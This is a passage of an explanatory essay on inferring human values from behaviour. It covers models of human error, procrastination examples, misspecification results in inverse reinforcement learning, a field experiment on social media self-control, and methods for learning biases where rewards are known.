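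A machine that imitates a person perfectly also copies their mistakes, so to do better than the person it needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". Two models can predict the same actions but classify different ones as mistakes, so a machine's accuracy in predicting behaviour does not show that its model of errors is right.

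Christiano also doubts that people have fixed goals that they pursue imperfectly. The goal that evolution shaped the brain to achieve might be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

### Nine days to finish a report

Procrastination shows how much inferences about people's values depend on the model of errors. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a tedious report. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her on any day, and finishing the report has a utility of 3 if she cares about it and 0 if she doesn't. Finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. She waits for eight days and writes the report on the ninth.

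Under the Boltzmann model with a β of 2, if Alice cares and plans well, she is about equally likely to work or wait on each of the first eight days, because working tomorrow is worth almost as much as working today. If she doesn't care, she waits 88% of the time. Alice may also care but have a *present bias*, giving everything after today only half its proper weight. Working today is then worth −1 + ½ · 3 = 0.5, while planning to work tomorrow is worth ½ · (3 − 1) = 1. So she tends to put the report off every day until the deadline, when working is better than never finishing. The table gives the probability of her behaviour under each explanation.

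| Explanation | Waits for the first six days | Waits for eight days, then works |
|---|---|---|
| Cares and plans well | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Doesn't care and plans well | 47% | 4.3% |
| Cares but has a present bias | 15% | 6.0% |

After six days, an observer who started out undecided and assumes that Alice plans well gives odds of 30 to 1 that she doesn't care. The odds are still 11 to 1 after she has finished the report. An observer who considers only two explanations, indifference and present bias, never goes beyond about 4 to 1 that she doesn't care, and ends up thinking it slightly more likely that she does.

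If ten students with the same goal all behave like Alice, the mistaken observer's odds multiply to about 30 billion to one. The extra students are strong evidence against the hypothesis that they care and plan well, but the observer hasn't considered that they might care and procrastinate.

Assuming the wrong bias can mislead us too. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the grass-and-rocks simulation), Gundotra and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes a present bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

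### How wrong can the model be?

Since no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, we need to know how much error is tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors leave the conclusions intact when data are unlimited. The easier of its two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

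| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | None | Cannot recover the ranking |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action in each situation is also the most common | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy, a form of maximum-entropy IRL | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong setting for the amount of randomness |

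The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly safe if people usually do the best thing, however oddly their mistakes are distributed. A mistake that most people make breaks this condition. At the harbour, both drivers take the slower road more than half the time, so the model gets the best road wrong.

Under the standard models, an observer who is wrong about how heavily people discount the future may also get the best policies wrong. Suppose exploring a new road would take drivers six extra minutes once and save them x minutes every day from tomorrow on. The future savings are worth x · γ / (1 − γ), which is 9x if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 4x if it is 0.8. If all drivers know this and none of them explores, an observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that the road saves less than 40 seconds a day. If the drivers' real γ is 0.8, it could save up to 90 seconds a day. Skalse and Abate find this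 sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

These results require the inferred reward to have exactly the right best policies, but Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct best policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how large the errors can be, using a distance between reward functions that is zero only when both rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

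This is more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' proportional bound. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established whether the smoothness condition behind that bound normally holds. They also object to measuring the error by the squared difference between rewards. Estimating one road's reward as −0.01 when it is really 0.01 is a tiny error on that measure, but it reverses the choice of road if the other road's reward is zero.

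### Time spent on phones

Phone use is a real example. From records of how long people spend on social media, a method that assumes people choose what they want would infer that they want to spend that long. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment to find out how much of this time people would have chosen in advance.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Separately, they offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each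 hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

The limits reduced phone use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Setting them was optional, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool. These choices suggest that people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

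The payments reduced app use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. The paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so using the apps less apparently reduces people's later desire to use them.

A simplified version of the study's model shows why usage records could not have revealed the problem. Let x be the hours someone spends on the apps, and suppose that they value this time in advance at

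a · x − (k / 2) · x²

where a measures how much they want the first moments of use and k how quickly the value of more time falls. When the time comes, temptation adds t · x. In advance, the person would choose a / k hours, but in the moment they choose (a + t) / k. The records reveal only the sum a + t, just as the harbour trips reveal only the sum of the true saving and the shared error. The limits separate the two, because people set them before the temptation arises.

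If we ignore habits, we can also use the two treatments to estimate roughly how strong the temptation is. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day and the limits reduced it by 22, so the temptation is worth about $1 an hour. Habits make its long-run effect larger, because overuse today increases demand tomorrow. With habits included, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This assumes the limits removed the whole problem. If they removed only part, the true share would be higher.

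The participants were volunteers, the study took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits. The 31% figure also depends on the model, whereas the 22-minute figure comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. But we could not find the less affected people by looking for light users, since some may use social media less because they enjoy it less.

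The brief also distinguishes addictive features, which people would rather not have if they chose in advance, from engaging ones, which make people want to spend more time. Both increase use, so a company that learned its users' values from time spent would count both as improvements.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

One reply to Mindermann and Armstrong is to watch people in tasks where we know what they want, learn what mistakes they make, and correct for those mistakes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and one had no bias. Each had a version that always took the action that seemed best and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula.

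In the main method, a neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then used the network to infer the rewards behind 1,000 other examples. A second method had no known rewards and assumed the demonstrator was close to perfect. It began with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

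The table shows the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. All the methods used the neural network except the last, which used an exact planning algorithm.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
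| Learn from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Start near perfect, then adjust | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Adjust without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume perfect behaviour, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The version that did not assume demonstrators were nearly perfect inferred practically worthless rewards, as the impossibility theorem would lead us to expect, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the demonstrator was perfect and the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 62% for the method that learned from known rewards. A company that chose its model by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's goals.

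Learning from known rewards helped most when demonstrators were both biased and noisy. With a noisy demonstrator who, like Alice, kept giving in to nearby rewards without expecting to, this method scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming Boltzmann rationality. Without noise, learning the biases did no better than assuming the demonstrator was perfect. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of these demonstrators eventually reached the best square, which was all an observer needed to see. They also found that the neural network's planning errors lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. With a perfect demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98% and the network 87%.

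Later work has largely removed that cost. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to go directly from behaviour to rewards, without imitating the planning in between. The training data pair recordings of behaviour with the rewards that the demonstrator was pursuing, and the network learns to minimise the average of

(predicted reward − true reward)²

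over many situations. This came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. It also worked on simulated robot tasks, even with very poor demonstrations. With enough data, Schwarzer and colleagues prove, no method can do better on average.

This approach can correct a mistake that everyone makes, because the known rewards reveal it without comparing people. For example, a delivery company that pays couriers more for arriving sooner could record their routes and discover that they all avoid the faster road at the harbour. But the correction is guaranteed only if people behave the same way in training and in use. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Couriers who plan their routes carefully might plan their evenings badly, and nobody can supply the correct rewards for an evening.

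### Removing the bias

Another reply is to remove a suspected bias and see how people's behaviour changes, for example by correcting the harbour sign for a random half of drivers. But this would not uncover a mistake that nobody already suspects.

We also need a reason to treat the later behaviour as closer to what people want. In the phone experiment, payments reduced use much more than limits did, but few people would say the payments revealed how much time participants wanted to spend. The limits are better evidence because participants chose them, but the conclusion still depends on trusting what people choose in advance over what they choose in the moment. Someone could argue that people plan too strictly and that relaxing on a phone after a hard day is a sensible change of mind.

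Allcott and colleagues have some evidence against this. Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. The payments also slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, mainly through better concentration. The limits had a smaller effect on that measure, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence makes it plausible that the advance choices were better, but someone still has to judge which choices count.

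### Asking people about their mistakes

People's own judgments can supply some of the missing assumptions. In the phone study, about 40% of participants said they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change. The records alone could not have separated these groups. People who said they wanted to use their phones less tended to respond more to the treatments, so their answers and their behavior supported each other.

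However, people can't report a mistake they don't know they are making. Participants who received neither treatment repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4% on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. At the harbour, drivers would sincerely say that they want the faster road and are already taking it.

Mindermann and Armstrong also point to evidence that even the order of questions changes people's judgments of their own values. In another study they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Combining statements with behaviour therefore requires modelling both how people misjudge their own values and how they fail to act on them. Combining them helps most when the two kinds of error have different causes. For example, if someone overuses a phone at night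 and regrets it the next morning, the use and the regret together are better evidence than either alone.

### Keeping to narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. Inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

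Driving is also easier because much of what matters can be checked without relying on anyone's judgment. An app can time both roads at the harbour, and a few trips by drivers who ignore the sign would be enough to show the mistake. But this works because we already know that drivers care about time. We can't find out by timing trips whether a city's drivers are right to prefer a quiet road, or whether they would still prefer it after living with the alternative.
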